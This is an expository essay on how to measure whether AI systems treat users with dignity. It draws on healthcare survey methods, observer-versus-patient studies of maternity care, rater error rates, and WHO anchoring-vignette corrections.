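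This is the most serious omission for AI systems. Suppose a man who has trouble finding words after a stroke asks an AI system about his benefits, and it misunderstands him three times. He gives up and asks his wife to type. A survey based on the PDI might record that he felt a burden to others, but it would have no question about whether the system had understood him. Albers and colleagues suggest adding an open question to the PDI, which he could use to explain what went wrong.

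The Dutch results don't justify dropping the items that scored badly, because most respondents were in good health and had to imagine the last phase of their lives. Among the dying patients in Chochinov's earlier survey, 66% thought that changes in appearance influenced dignity, perhaps because people care more about their appearance once illness has changed it. Tang and colleagues, who studied people leaving intensive care, similarly caution that earlier use of the PDI with critically ill patients does not establish that it measures the same thing in survivors. Most users of AI systems are not ill, so they differ from those patients much more than the survivors do.

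### Reflective and formative constructs

How much a missing item matters depends on what kind of construct dignity is. A reflective construct causes its indicators. For example, a fever raises the readings of thermometers in both the mouth and the ear, so a doctor can still tell the patient's temperature with only one of them. A formative construct is made up of its components, so leaving one out changes what the score means.

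Lamberton and colleagues compare dignity to socioeconomic status, a formative construct made up of income, education and occupation. These components need not change together. A surgeon who retires, for example, loses income but keeps the same education. Income alone therefore cannot stand in for socioeconomic status, and they object to replacing dignity with autonomy or fairness for the same reason. They add that the components of dignity may differ between settings, as those of socioeconomic status may differ between countries.

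They support this with an analogy rather than data, and the PDI's correlations cannot settle the question. A reflective construct would produce strong correlations, but the components of a formative one can correlate too, as income and education often do. Severe illness could also worsen nearly every item at once, even if the items had nothing else in common.

The items' content is more informative. Needing help in the toilet may cause a loss of dignity but can hardly result from one. "Not feeling worthwhile or valued" is more like a result, and "feeling depressed" could be either. The PDI therefore seems largely formative, with some reflective items. The five-item scale of felt respect looks reflective, because someone who feels treated with dignity will usually also feel respected and valued. Lamberton and colleagues' comparison fits the sources of dignity better than the feeling of having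 it.

Whether dignity is a reflective or a formative construct changes what counts as a good questionnaire. Researchers testing the Inpatient Dignity Scale in Athens dropped an item that did not correlate with the others in its group, which raised alpha. This is sensible for a reflective construct, because the item was probably measuring something else, but it could be a serious mistake for a formative one. For example, if an AI system's courtesy is unrelated to how well it protects privacy, dropping privacy for that reason will raise alpha but make the score a worse measure of dignity.

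### Choosing weights

If dignity is formative, somebody has to decide how much each component counts and defend that decision. Simply adding up the items still weights each component by its number of items. In the Mandarin PDI, 15 of the 25 items belong to the existential distress factor, which correlates with the total at 0.98. Only two items cover needing help with daily tasks and bodily functions, and that factor correlates with the total at 0.41.

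The Dutch results show that a weighted dignity score can depend heavily on whose priorities the weights reflect. Suppose one patient's only problem is that she cannot manage her bodily functions, and another's is that staff treat him with disrespect. Both rate their problem 5, so their unweighted totals are the same. If the percentages from Right to Die-NL were used as rough weights, her problem would count for more (73 against 52), but his would count for more with the percentages from the wish-to-live group (57 against 41).

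An evaluator could instead estimate the weights by asking users how far the system treated them with dignity overall, then calculating which weights on the component scores best predict their answers. This is better than guessing, but the weights would still reflect the views of the people surveyed. A system could score well under those weights and still do badly on something that matters greatly to a small minority.

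### Whether good treatment can offset humiliation

Weights alone do not settle whether a high score on one component should make up for a low score on another. Averaging the scores always allows this. Suppose raters score two hypothetical AI systems from 0 to 10 on four components.

| Component | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Courtesy | 9 | 6 |
| Answering the question the user asked | 9 | 6 |
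| Leaving decisions to the user | 9 | 6 |
| Keeping private matters private | 2 | 8 |
| **Average** | **7.25** | **6.5** |
| **Worst component** | **2** | **6** |

System A is better on average, but system B is better if each is judged by its lowest component score. System A is charming but often reveals people's secrets, as the hospital's assistant did in its email to the woman's employer. The assistant's good manners would not have made up for that. The score's designer could also put B ahead by using a weighted average in which privacy counts for more than a third of the total. System A's developer would have an obvious reason to prefer equal weights.

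The worst-component rule has its own faults. It would rank a system that scored 5 on courtesy and 10 on everything else below system B, though most users would probably prefer the first system. The rule also magnifies raters' mistakes. Suppose a system deserves to pass every component, but raters have a 5% chance of wrongly failing it on each one, independently of the others. The chance that it fails at least one is about 19% with four components and 72% with 25. The childbirth checklist in Addis Ababa had a similar weakness, since a single "yes" decided the result.

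One compromise is to set a minimum score for the components on which failure would be humiliating, and to average scores only for systems that meet it. A minimum of 4 for privacy would disqualify system A, while the system with mediocre manners would beat system B. The evaluator would have to justify the minimum, but buyers could at least see it and object.

The evaluator should also apply the minimum to individual conversations. Suppose a system protects privacy perfectly in 98 conversations, scoring 10 in each, and exposes the user's secrets in two, scoring 0. Its average for privacy is 9.8, so it would pass a minimum of 4, and the worst-component rule would not reveal the two failures either. If the evaluator reported the share of conversations that fell below the minimum, in this case 2%, a hospital that expected 50,000 conversations a year could estimate that about 1,000 of them would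 expose a patient's secrets.

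## Whether outside raters see what the person experienced

The estimate of 1,000 exposed secrets depends on the accuracy of the raters who read the conversations. A rater can usually tell that a message revealed something private, but raters are more likely to disagree about contempt or condescension, and the user may agree with none of them. Neither EUDAIMONIA nor ImpactBench checked its judge against the experience of real users. Childbirth researchers have tested outside raters this way, by placing observers in maternity wards and later asking the women they had observed how staff had treated them.

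### How the time and place of an interview change the answers

In 2013 Sando and colleagues interviewed 1,914 women in a private room at a large hospital in Dar es Salaam, three to six hours after they had given birth, and 15% reported some form of disrespect or abuse. Four to six weeks later the researchers interviewed 64 of them again at home, and 70% did. (The paper also gives a count of 50 women, which would be 78%, but the increase is very large either way.) The share dissatisfied with their care rose from 1.2% to 28.6%.

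One likely reason is courtesy bias, the tendency to give answers that won't offend the service provider or the interviewer. Women who were still in the hospital may also have worried that a complaint would affect their care, although the researchers assured them it would not. Sando and colleagues add that women may feel too exhausted and relieved just after a birth to judge how staff treated them, and that the first interview may have made them more alert to disrespect by the time of the second.

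The two percentages are not a fair before-and-after comparison. All 64 women came from a group of 94 whose births the researchers had also observed, usually for six to eight hours, whereas nobody had observed the other 1,820. Being observed for so long may have made these women think harder about their care. The paper also doesn't report what the 64 had said in the hospital, so they may have been unusually unhappy from the start.

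However, the answers to one question show that some women changed their accounts. In the hospital, 17 of the 1,914 women said that staff had left them uncovered during the delivery or an examination. At home, 31 of the 64 said so. Even if all 17 were among the 64, at least 14 women must have mentioned it only at home.

The observers' records support the answers women gave later at home. In the 197 births they watched, staff left 58% of the mothers uncovered during delivery. But women's answers about consent changed much less after they went home. Observers recorded that staff did not ask permission for the first examination in 84% of cases, while only 0.2% of women answering in the hospital and 5% answering at home reported care without consent. Many women probably didn't report it because they had never expected staff to ask.

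The difference between the two interviews is sometimes smaller. *Disrespectful and abusive treatment during facility delivery* (2018) found that 19% of women in north-eastern Tanzania reported mistreatment as they left the facility and 28% did so at follow-up.

Courtesy bias can also affect ratings of an AI system. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) describes a six-week study of a chatbot that coached people to exercise more. One participant was at first afraid to give it negative feedback in case "the bot would be mad at me".

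### What observers saw and women did not report

In Uttar Pradesh, India, nurses observed births at 81 public health facilities and looked for six kinds of mistreatment, such as slapping, threats and abusive language. *Discordance in self-report and observation data on mistreatment of women by providers* (Dey, Shakya and colleagues, 2017) compared their records with interviews of the same 875 women at home two to four weeks later. The nurses recorded mistreatment in 22.4% of births, but only 9.1% of the women reported any of the six kinds.

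Much of the gap came from staff pushing hard on the woman's abdomen. The nurses recorded this in 11.4% of births, but only 1.7% of women reported it. A woman in labour may not notice it, or may assume it is part of a normal delivery. The two figures for abusive language were close (3.0% and 2.6%), and women reported unavailable staff more often than the nurses recorded it (5.1% against 3.2%).

Women who had married young, and women whose birth attendant was older, were less likely to report mistreatment that a nurse had recorded. Dey and colleagues suggest that women who are used to harsh treatment from their elders may not see it as mistreatment. But they warn that observers who expect poor care may record too much of it, and no second nurse checked the records.

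The gap was much wider at two hospitals in Tanzania. *Measuring respectful maternal and newborn care in Nepal* (Basnet, Sacks and colleagues, 2025) cites a study there in which observers recorded disrespect or abuse in 69.8% of births, while 9.9% of women reported it. By the end of that study, the observers' figure had fallen to about a third and the women's to about 7%. A manager who relied on the observers would have thought that mistreatment had more than halved, although the rate women reported fell by only two or three percentage points.

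Basnet and colleagues compared observations and discharge interviews for 22,832 women at three hospitals in Nepal, and the two methods agreed about as often as they would by chance. According to the observers, staff treated 96.4% of the women with kindness and respect, and 99.0% of the women said that staff had respected them. The two methods agreed for 95.4% of the women, which the researchers call near-perfect agreement. But because almost every answer was "yes", chance alone would produce agreement of 0.964 × 0.990 + 0.036 × 0.010, or about 95.5%.

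The negative answers show this more directly. Observers thought that staff had treated 3.6% of the women without respect, and 1.0% of the women said this about their own treatment. The two methods disagreed for 4.6% of the women, which is the sum of these figures, so the observers and the women must have reported almost entirely different cases.

Observers and mothers also disagreed about plain facts. Observers recorded that 3.9% of babies had skin-to-skin contact with their mothers, while 37.9% of mothers said they had held their babies this way immediately after the birth. Some mothers may have been thinking of later contact, or may not have known what the term meant.

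*Directly observed and reported respectful maternity care received during childbirth* (Esan, Maswime and Blaauw, 2022) compares two scores for the care 269 women received in Ibadan, Nigeria, one based on observation and the other on an interview with the woman at least 12 hours after the birth. The scores correlated at only 0.164, so each accounts for less than 3% of the variation in the other. The interview scores were much higher, although observers saw staff hit 28% of the women. Part of the difference arose because observers gave their lowest marks for consent and privacy, which the women's questionnaire did not cover.

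Mistreatment will show up almost everywhere if the checklist is broad enough. *An investigation into mistreatment of women during labour and childbirth* (Sharma, Penn-Kekana and colleagues, 2019) analysed observations of 275 mothers at 26 hospitals in Uttar Pradesh and found that every mother experienced at least one item on the list. One of the most common was not being offered a choice of birthing position (92%). Similarly, when Dey and colleagues asked women about 17 kinds of mistreatment instead of six, the share who reported any rose from 9.1% to 77.3%, mostly because of questions about information and consent. These figures therefore don't show that observers always see more than women do.

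### Choosing whose account to treat as correct

Mehrtash, Bohren and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing observed occurrence of mistreatment during childbirth with women's self-report*, studied 1,536 women in Ghana, Guinea and Nigeria. Observers stayed with each woman from admission until two hours after the birth, and interviewers questioned her up to eight weeks later in a private place she chose. The researchers treated the women's accounts as correct and calculated the observers' sensitivity (the share of cases of mistreatment they detected) and specificity (the share of non-cases they left unflagged).

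Sensitivity was 61% and specificity 73% for verbal abuse, compared with 44% and 89% for physical abuse. The observers did worst on stigma, which covered negative comments about things like a woman's age, religion or education. They recorded it for only two of the 57 women who reported it.

These figures measure the observers' mistakes only if the women were right. Mehrtash and colleagues argue that a woman is the expert on her own experience, but they acknowledge that most validation studies of care for mothers and newborns treat the observer as correct. The table shows how much this choice affects Dey and colleagues' results by counting the women for whom each source reported at least one of the six kinds of mistreatment.

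| | Woman reported mistreatment | Woman did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Observer recorded mistreatment** | 47 | 149 | 196 |
| **Observer did not** | 33 | 646 | 679 |
| **Total** | 80 | 795 | 875 |

If the women were right, the observers detected 47 of 80 cases (59%) and recorded another 149 that had not happened. If the observers were right, the women reported only 47 of 196 cases (24%), and 33 of them reported something that had not happened.

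Neither choice suits every question, and no general rule works even for physical acts. The nurses in Uttar Pradesh recorded forceful pressure on the abdomen nearly seven times as often as women reported it, but the observers in Ghana, Guinea and Nigeria recorded it about half as often as women reported it. Those observers were not health workers, so they may have been less likely to recognise it.

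An evaluator could ask raters whether the ibuprofen reply explained blood pressure unprompted, ask the engineer whether it felt insulting, and keep the two answers separate.

### How rater errors distort a benchmark

Suppose a rater of AI conversations detects verbal abuse as well as the observers in Mehrtash and colleagues' study, with 61% sensitivity and 73% specificity. The table shows the expected results if the rater read 2,000 conversations, depending on how many were really abusive.

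| Really abusive | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Total flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 (40%) | 488 | 324 | 812 (40.6%) | 60% |
| 400 (20%) | 244 | 432 | 676 (33.8%) | 36% |
| 100 (5%) | 61 | 513 | 574 (28.7%) | 11% |

When 40% of the conversations are abusive, the rater misjudges 636 conversations, but the 312 missed cases and 324 false alarms nearly cancel out, so the total number rated abusive is almost exactly right. This is how Mehrtash and colleagues could find that observers estimated the overall rate of verbal abuse fairly well but were often wrong about individual women. At lower rates, false alarms outnumber missed cases. If only 5% of conversations are abusive, a developer who investigated every flag would find about nine in ten mistaken.

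The errors also make improvement hard to see. If a developer reduced abuse from 20% of conversations to 5%, the share flagged would fall only from 33.8% to 28.7%. With these error rates, the measured difference between any two systems is about a third of the real difference (0.61 + 0.73 − 1 = 0.34).

An evaluator who knows the rater's error rates can correct for them by subtracting the false-alarm rate of 0.27 from the share of conversations flagged and dividing the result by 0.34. If the rater flags 30% of conversations, the corrected estimate is 0.03 / 0.34, so about 9% were abusive. A small error in the false-alarm rate can change this estimate greatly. If the rate were 0.29 instead of 0.27, the estimate would fall to about 3%. The correction could also be unfair when comparing systems, because a rater who mistakes bluntness for contempt will raise more false alarms about a blunt system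 than about a gentle one.

Counting only the conversations that two raters both flag would help if their mistakes were independent. If 5% of conversations were abusive, the share of flags that are correct would rise from 11% to 21%, but the pair would detect only 37% of the abusive conversations. The gain would be smaller if the raters tended to make the same mistakes, which is a particular concern with model judges because they may have learned from much of the same text.

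### Comparing model judges with the users themselves

Judges can agree and still all be wrong about how the person felt. Three model judges, or three hired annotators, could all consider "Well done for asking!" friendly even though the engineer felt insulted.

Raters can agree with one another without accurately identifying what a person felt. For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 123 people to label the emotions in 729 of their own social media posts. Six human annotators and five language models then labelled each post. On average across the emotions, the models detected half of those the writers had reported, and 38% of the labels they applied were right. The human annotators detected fewer, with 29% for those of the same age group, gender and race as the writer and 24% for those who differed in at least two of these. The models generally agreed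 with one another more than the annotators did, but the kappa between the models' majority label and the writer's label was not above 0.45 for any emotion.

The people in that study were describing their own feelings, not how someone had treated them. *SENSE-7* (Suh, Le and colleagues, 2025) is a closer comparison. It asked 109 employees of a large technology company to talk to AI systems about real tasks and problems, and to rate the empathy of each reply. GPT-4o predicted the users' average ratings from 672 of the conversations. Its predictions correlated with the real ratings at 0.369, and 48.7% were correct after rounding to the five points of the scale.

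This is less impressive than it looks, because users' ratings averaged "very good" in 314 of the 672 conversations. A judge that always answered "very good" would have been right 46.7% of the time. The correlation shows that GPT-4o detected some differences between conversations, and newer models may do better. But only 20 conversations averaged "poor" or "very poor", so the test provides little evidence about whether a judge can find the worst ones.

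Some users' comments show what an outside rater might miss. One participant, worried about making progress on several projects, received seven suggestions and told the AI system that the suggestions were overwhelming. The system apologised and offered three simpler ones. An outside rater might give it credit for apologising and adapting, but the participant rated the reply "poor", called the empathy superficial and wrote that a person who answered this way would have left them feeling "invalidated". Conversations with at least one poorly rated reply also received much lower overall ratings, so a rater who misses one bad reply could seriously misjudge the whole conversation.

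The exercise coach study found the opposite problem, in which an AI judge detected a difference that many users did not. Participants used three versions of the chatbot, one of them deliberately unempathetic. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 237 conversations and gave that version significantly lower marks on all three measures of empathy. But the 13 participants in the main analysis did not rate the versions significantly differently, and many of those interviewed afterwards had not noticed a change.

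*Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* concludes that relying on laypeople's ratings may underestimate the effects of empathy. This has some support, since users found the chatbot's advice slightly more useful in conversations that the judge considered warmer (a correlation of 0.249). But 13 people are too few to rule out a modest difference in the ratings. And if dignity is what the person reports, a change in tone that users neither notice nor care about has not affected their dignity, even if a judge can clearly detect it.

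Other researchers have compared model judges only with outside raters, even when the people concerned had rated the replies themselves. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) uses data from an experiment in which people described a personal situation, received a reply and rated how heard it made them feel. But it compares the models with ratings from 1,449 other people, who guessed how the reply would make the person feel. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) also checks its judges against independent raters. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), independent raters gave replies from three language models higher marks for empathy (4.14 to 4.20) than replies from people with a background in psychology (3.71). The people who wrote the 101 Reddit posts asking for support did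 not rate the replies to them.

A reply can also score high for empathy without being respectful. The designers of the exercise coach counted praise, such as "You are a fantastic mom", as one way to express empathy. By that standard, "Well done for asking!" could raise the ibuprofen reply's score. An evaluator would need to validate a judge of condescension separately, by comparing its verdicts with users' reports of condescension in their own conversations.

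Such a test would have to be fairly large. If 5% of users feel that a system talked down to them, an evaluator would need answers from about 2,000 users to find 100 who felt this way. If the judge flagged 61 of those 100 conversations, its sensitivity would be 61%, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Surveying only the users whose conversations the judge flagged would take less work, but it would miss the other 39. To limit courtesy bias, someone other than the system should ask the questions, after the conversation ends but while the user still remembers it.

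## Whether ratings can be compared between people and cultures

When users rate how respectfully an AI system treats them, they judge by what they are used to. If most people in a group expect little respect, a survey could suggest that the system treats that group best, even if it treats everyone alike.

The World Health Organization (WHO) met this problem when it tried to compare how health systems around the world treat their patients.

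### Dignity in the World Health Survey

The WHO measures health system responsiveness, which is how well a system meets people's legitimate expectations about the parts of care that do not directly improve health. It has eight domains: dignity, autonomy, choice of provider, clear communication, confidentiality, prompt attention, basic amenities such as clean rooms, and access to family and community support. In this measure, dignity means receiving care in a respectful, caring and non-discriminatory setting. The WHO treats autonomy as a separate domain, whereas Lamberton and colleagues treat it as a component of dignity.

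In the World Health Survey of 2002–2003, interviewers in 70 countries asked people to rate their most recent contact with the health system from "very good" to "very bad". The longer version of the survey had two questions on dignity, one about how respectfully staff had greeted and talked to the patient, and one about how well they had respected the patient's privacy during examinations and treatment.

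Respondents also used the same scale to rate short stories about other patients. *Vignettes and health systems responsiveness in cross-country comparative analyses* (Rice, Robone and Smith, 2009) reproduces one about a woman called Anya, who takes her baby for a vaccination. The nurse says hello but does not ask their names, then examines Anya as well and makes her take off her shirt in the waiting room. Respondents gave separate ratings for how respectfully the nurse greeted and talked to Anya and how well the nurse respected her privacy.

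Such stories are called anchoring vignettes. Everyone hears the same story, so differences in how people rate it may show that they use the scale differently. Each dignity question had five vignettes, describing better and worse treatment. To keep the interviews short, each respondent rated vignettes for only two of the eight domains.

### Correcting ratings by hand

Suppose two users each give an AI reply 4 out of 5 for respect. Both then rate the same condescending reply, and the first user gives it a 4 while the second gives it a 2. The first user therefore rated the AI reply no better than the condescending one, while the second rated it clearly better.

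*Reducing Cross-Cultural Comparability Bias Obtained with Measurement Invariance Analysis* (Menold, Biddle and colleagues, 2023) describes a rule for this correction. With one vignette, a rating becomes 1 if it is below the person's rating of the vignette, 2 if it is equal and 3 if it is above. The first user's 4 becomes a 2, and the second user's becomes a 3. Adding a second vignette, such as a courteous reply, gives five positions, from below the worse vignette (1) to above the better one (5).

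| User | Own reply | Condescending reply | Courteous reply | Corrected position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Second | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Third | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2, 3 or 4 |

The third user sees no difference between the two fixed replies, so the rule cannot give a single position. Analysts have to choose the lowest possible position, the highest, or one in between.

Subtracting half a point from every rating by a lenient group may not make its ratings comparable with other groups'. Valentine, Verdes-Tennant and Bonsel (2015), in *Health systems' responsiveness and reporting behaviour*, analysed 150,000 respondents in 64 countries and found that people more often stretched or shrank the scale than moved all their ratings up or down. For example, someone who avoids extreme answers might give dreadful treatment a 2 and superb treatment a 4 on a five-point scale. Subtracting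 half a point would make the 2 more accurate but the 4 less so. Vignettes describing very bad and very good treatment can reveal this pattern.

### The statistical model

The rule works only for people who rated the vignettes themselves. Rice and colleagues used a statistical model, the hierarchical ordered probit model, which estimates how people with particular traits use the scale and applies the result to everyone with those traits. It has three parts:

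- The level of treatment a person received is *Zβ* + *e*. *Z* stands for traits such as age, sex, education, income and country, *β* for their effects, and *e* for random variation with standard deviation *σ*. This level is latent, meaning that nobody can observe it directly.
- Four thresholds divide the latent scale into the five possible answers. Threshold *j* is *μⱼ* = *Xγⱼ*, where *X* again stands for the person's traits, so different kinds of people can have different thresholds.
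- The level of treatment in vignette *k* is *ηₖ* plus random variation. The value of *ηₖ* is the same for every respondent.

The probability that a person chooses answer *j* is then Φ((*μⱼ* − *Zβ*)/*σ*) − Φ((*μⱼ₋₁* − *Zβ*)/*σ*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A standard ordered probit model is similar but uses the same thresholds for everyone.

An example shows why the model needs vignettes. Suppose 31% of younger users and 58% of older users call an AI system's replies "very good". With *σ* = 1, this could happen if the system treated both groups equally well, at level 1.0, but younger users said "very good" only above 1.5 and older users above 0.8. It could also happen if both groups had a threshold of 1.5 and the system treated older users better, at level 1.7 rather than 1.0. The ratings alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

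Suppose both groups rate a vignette at level 0. If they have the same threshold of 1.5, about 7% of each group will call it "very good". If older users have the lower threshold, 21% of them will. After using the vignette ratings to estimate the thresholds, an analyst can apply the younger users' threshold to everyone, and the estimate for both groups becomes 31%.

Vignettes make ratings comparable only under two assumptions. Response consistency means that people use the scale in the same way for the vignettes as for their own experience. A user breaks this assumption if they are fond of a chatbot and forgive it for things that would seem rude in a story. Vignette equivalence means that everyone sees a vignette as showing the same level of the same quality. This assumption fails if some respondents see taking off a shirt in a waiting room as a minor inconvenience and others see it as a serious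 humiliation.

### How the country rankings changed

Rice and colleagues applied the model to patients' ratings of hospital stays. They divided the countries into three groups by the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income. The table shows results for the respect question in seven of the 27 countries in the highest group. The adjusted figures estimate how many patients would have answered "very good" if everyone had used the scale as Mexicans did.

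| Country | Answered "very good" | Rank | Adjusted | Adjusted rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 61.9% | 1 | 28.4% | 11 |
| Denmark | 61.0% | 2 | 54.6% | 2 |
| Finland | 49.3% | 7 | 55.1% | 1 |
| Bosnia | 36.1% | 15 | 18.6% | 23 |
| Netherlands | 35.3% | 17 | 38.8% | 7 |
| Italy | 26.2% | 23 | 9.4% | 27 |
| Mexico | 16.3% | 27 | 17.7% | 24 |

Austrians were much more willing than Mexicans to call the same treatment "very good", and adjusting for such differences removed about three-quarters of the gap between the two countries. But the adjustment did not make countries more alike overall. The gap between the top and bottom countries was 45.6 percentage points before adjustment and 45.7 after.

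Rankings changed even more in the other two groups. In the middle group of 27 countries, the Philippines rose from 26th to 6th. In the lowest group of 11 countries, a statistical test could not rule out that the raw and adjusted rankings were unrelated.

Some of these changes may come from the model rather than from how people use the scale. Rice, Robone and Smith (2008) warn in *International Comparison of Public Sector Performance* that analysts should compare countries only if the model reproduces each country's actual answers well. In the later study, 15.0% of patients in Guatemala answered "very good" on respect, but the model predicted 8.0%. Guatemala's eight-place rise after adjustment is therefore hard to trust.

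The earlier study covered 18 countries in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. After adjustment, Denmark dropped from first to tenth on waiting times but rose from second to first on respect. People can evidently be lenient about one aspect of care and not another. An evaluator of AI systems would therefore need separate vignettes for courtesy, privacy and each of the other components.

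### Whether the assumptions hold

A companion paper, *Analysis of the Validity of the Vignette Approach to Correct for Heterogeneity* (Rice, Robone and Smith, 2009), tested vignette equivalence in several ways. If people everywhere see the vignettes alike, they should at least rank them in roughly the same order. In nearly every country, more than 90% of respondents did so. However, the test was lenient because it allowed small departures from the standard order and counted ties as agreement with it. Someone who rated all five vignettes "good" would have passed. People can also agree that one vignette is worse than another but disagree about how bad either is.

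For dignity, the researchers also ran the model separately on groups of countries with similar values, such as Catholic, Protestant and formerly communist countries in Europe. The estimated differences between countries were much the same as when they analysed all the countries together. They concluded that their results did not contradict vignette equivalence. That is a fair summary, because none of the tests could have shown that a Finn and a Mexican see Anya's treatment as equally bad.

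They could not test response consistency because that requires an objective measure to compare with people's ratings, and no physical test can show how respectfully a nurse spoke to someone. Health researchers do have objective measures. Dasgupta, in *Systematic measurement error in self-reported health*, used physical measurements and performance tests in India and found support for response consistency.

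Someone evaluating an AI system could come closer to testing response consistency, which means that people rate their own experience and other people's by the same standard. Suppose 400 people ask the system the same question and receive the same reply. They rate it, and a week later they rate the same reply in a story about somebody else. If they tend to give their own reply a 4 and the one in the story a 2, response consistency has failed.

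### Wealth, education and language

People in the same country can also use a rating scale differently. *Socio-economic disparities in health system responsiveness in India* analysed people's most recent outpatient visits in six Indian states in 2007–2008. It used vignettes to correct for differences in how people rated care, and still found socio-economic disparities.

*Health system responsiveness to older adults with functional limitations and socio-economic vulnerability*, also from India, found that poorer people and people from lower castes reported worse treatment. It suggests the true gap may be wider, because people from disadvantaged backgrounds may expect less or be afraid to criticise staff. This is plausible, but the Indian data in the World Health Survey only partly support it. More educated patients rated the dignity vignettes more strictly, but richer patients were more willing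 than poorer ones to call the same treatment "very good". When Rice and colleagues corrected for this, the gap in respect between the richest and poorest thirds of patients shrank from 0.37 to 0.24 on the latent scale. In Malaysia, the correction widened the gap from 0.02 to 0.20.

An evaluator can't assume that disadvantaged users rate more leniently than others. Which group appears more lenient may even depend on the vignettes used to correct the ratings. *Does reporting behaviour bias the measurement of social inequalities in self-rated health* found that correcting the ratings of older Indonesians widened the health gap between more and less educated people. An earlier Indonesian study had found that uncorrected ratings overstated this gap. The later study used fewer and simpler vignettes, a narrower age range and newer data, which may help explain the difference.

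To compare languages, Menold and colleagues gave a seven-item version of the WHO questionnaire to refugees in south-west Germany, of whom 183 answered in English and 121 in Arabic. Most of the English group came from Nigeria or Gambia, and most of the Arabic group from Syria or Iraq. They tested three conditions for a fair comparison: the items form the same group in both languages, each item is as closely related to the underlying quality in one language as in the other, and people who were treated equally well give the same answers on average in both. The original ratings met none of these conditions.

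After correction with vignettes, the ratings did much better, and in one version of the analysis they met all three conditions. Correcting only for age, sex, education and health insurance did not achieve this. But the simple correction rule improved comparability only when the researchers gave people the highest possible position in ambiguous cases like the third user's, not when they gave them the lowest. A second method, which adjusted for thresholds estimated with a hierarchical ordered probit model, also helped, although in the main analysis the ratings still failed the second condition. The two language groups gave the vignettes similar average ratings, so a simple difference in strictness cannot explain the original problem. With only 304 people, the tests could have missed remaining differences.

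### What vignettes would cost an AI evaluator

A full set of vignettes makes a survey much longer. With five vignettes for each of seven questions, Menold and colleagues would have needed 35 extra questions, so they divided the vignettes among groups of respondents. An AI evaluator could do the same. If 2,000 users each rated three vignettes, each of the 35 would receive about 171 ratings. Users should rate their own conversation first, since a vignette about condescension could make them notice it in the reply they received.

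Some comparisons don't need vignettes. If an evaluator randomly assigns 1,000 users to each of two AI systems, both systems will have about the same mix of strict and lenient users, so their average ratings can be compared fairly. Vignettes are worth using when the comparison is between different groups of users, for instance if a hospital wants to know whether its assistant treats Arabic speakers as respectfully as it treats English speakers.

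Another way to avoid the problem is to ask people which of two replies is better. A strict user is strict about both, so the strictness cancels out. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a study that used this method. In it, 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom compared 28 AI models. Participants chose a topic and sent each message to two unnamed models at once. After at least three exchanges, they chose the better model or declared a tie on each of four qualities and overall.

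Participants differed more by age than by ethnicity or politics. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political groups. For example, Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18–34 and fifth among those aged 55 or over. In the same age groups in the United Kingdom, it ranked second and tenth. Participants did not use a rating scale, so differences in how people use one cannot explain this. Younger and older people may have wanted different things from a reply or chosen different topics.

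The study did not ask about dignity. Its closest categories were communication style, and trust, ethics and safety. On trust, ethics and safety, 65% of comparisons were ties, compared with 10% when people chose an overall winner. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may have become equally safe, or that ordinary conversations rarely test these qualities, and they recommend using scenarios designed to test them. Comparisons of dignity could also produce many ties, since most people who ask for a recipe or a football score will see nothing disrespectful in either reply.

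A tie also doesn't show how good the two replies were. If both models had told the engineer "Well done for asking!", the engineer could have found both replies insulting and still declared a tie. An evaluator would need a rating, or a fixed reply for comparison, to detect this.

### When a different rating reflects a different standard

The correction treats a low rating of a vignette as a sign of strictness, but the person may really experience the treatment it describes as less respectful. Suppose an AI system addresses everyone by first name. Users in one country find this friendly and give it a 4. Users in another, where only family and close friends use first names, give it a 2. Each group then gives the same rating it gave the system to a vignette in which a system calls a stranger by their first name. After correction, every user's experience is equal to the vignette, and the difference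 between the countries disappears.

That result is correct as a measure of whether the system behaved the same way towards both groups, but wrong as a measure of personal dignity, because the system offended only one group. People who define dignity by observable treatment therefore have more reason to make the correction than people who define it by what the person reports.

However, uncorrected ratings are higher when people expect less. Low expectations probably explain why so few of the women in Dar es Salaam reported examinations without consent. The WHO's definition refers to *legitimate* expectations, which implies that a hospital should not get a better score because its patients have learned to put up with bad treatment. But someone then has to decide which expectations are legitimate, and that decision can't be made with a statistical model.

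Comparing ratings of several vignettes can at least show where groups disagree. The table gives invented averages for three groups of users.

| Fixed reply | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the person's question | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Explains a basic word unasked | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Uses the person's first name | 5 | 4 | 2 |

Group B rates every reply one point lower than group A, which looks like stricter use of the scale, but people who feel every kind of disrespect more keenly would give the same ratings. Group C agrees with group A except about first names, so it probably has a different standard of courtesy. Correcting the ratings to remove this difference would hide a fault that the developer could fix.

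An evaluator could publish both the corrected and uncorrected figures and list the vignettes on which groups disagree. For group C, the developer could have the system ask people how they would like to be addressed.

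## Whether feeling respected by a machine shows that one was respected

If a system asks people what they want to be called and then uses that name, most of them will probably feel more respected, but it is harder to say whether anyone has respected them. Healthcare researchers could ignore this question because their questionnaires concern nurses and doctors, who can respect a patient or fail to. A chatbot may have no attitude to its users at all. A survey could reliably measure a television viewer's feeling that a newsreader is fond of them, even though the newsreader doesn't know the viewer exists.

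### The argument that a chatbot cannot respect anyone

In *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity*, van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025) argue that chatbots cannot respect their users, and that users offend their own dignity when they treat a chatbot as if it could. They start from the philosopher Stephen Darwall's example of someone standing on your foot. You can demand that the person move, without asking a favour or arguing that moving would make the world better. A person who respects you will move and apologise. Your demand assumes that the other person can understand it and can make demands of you in turn. On this view, respect is a relation between people who can hold each other to account.

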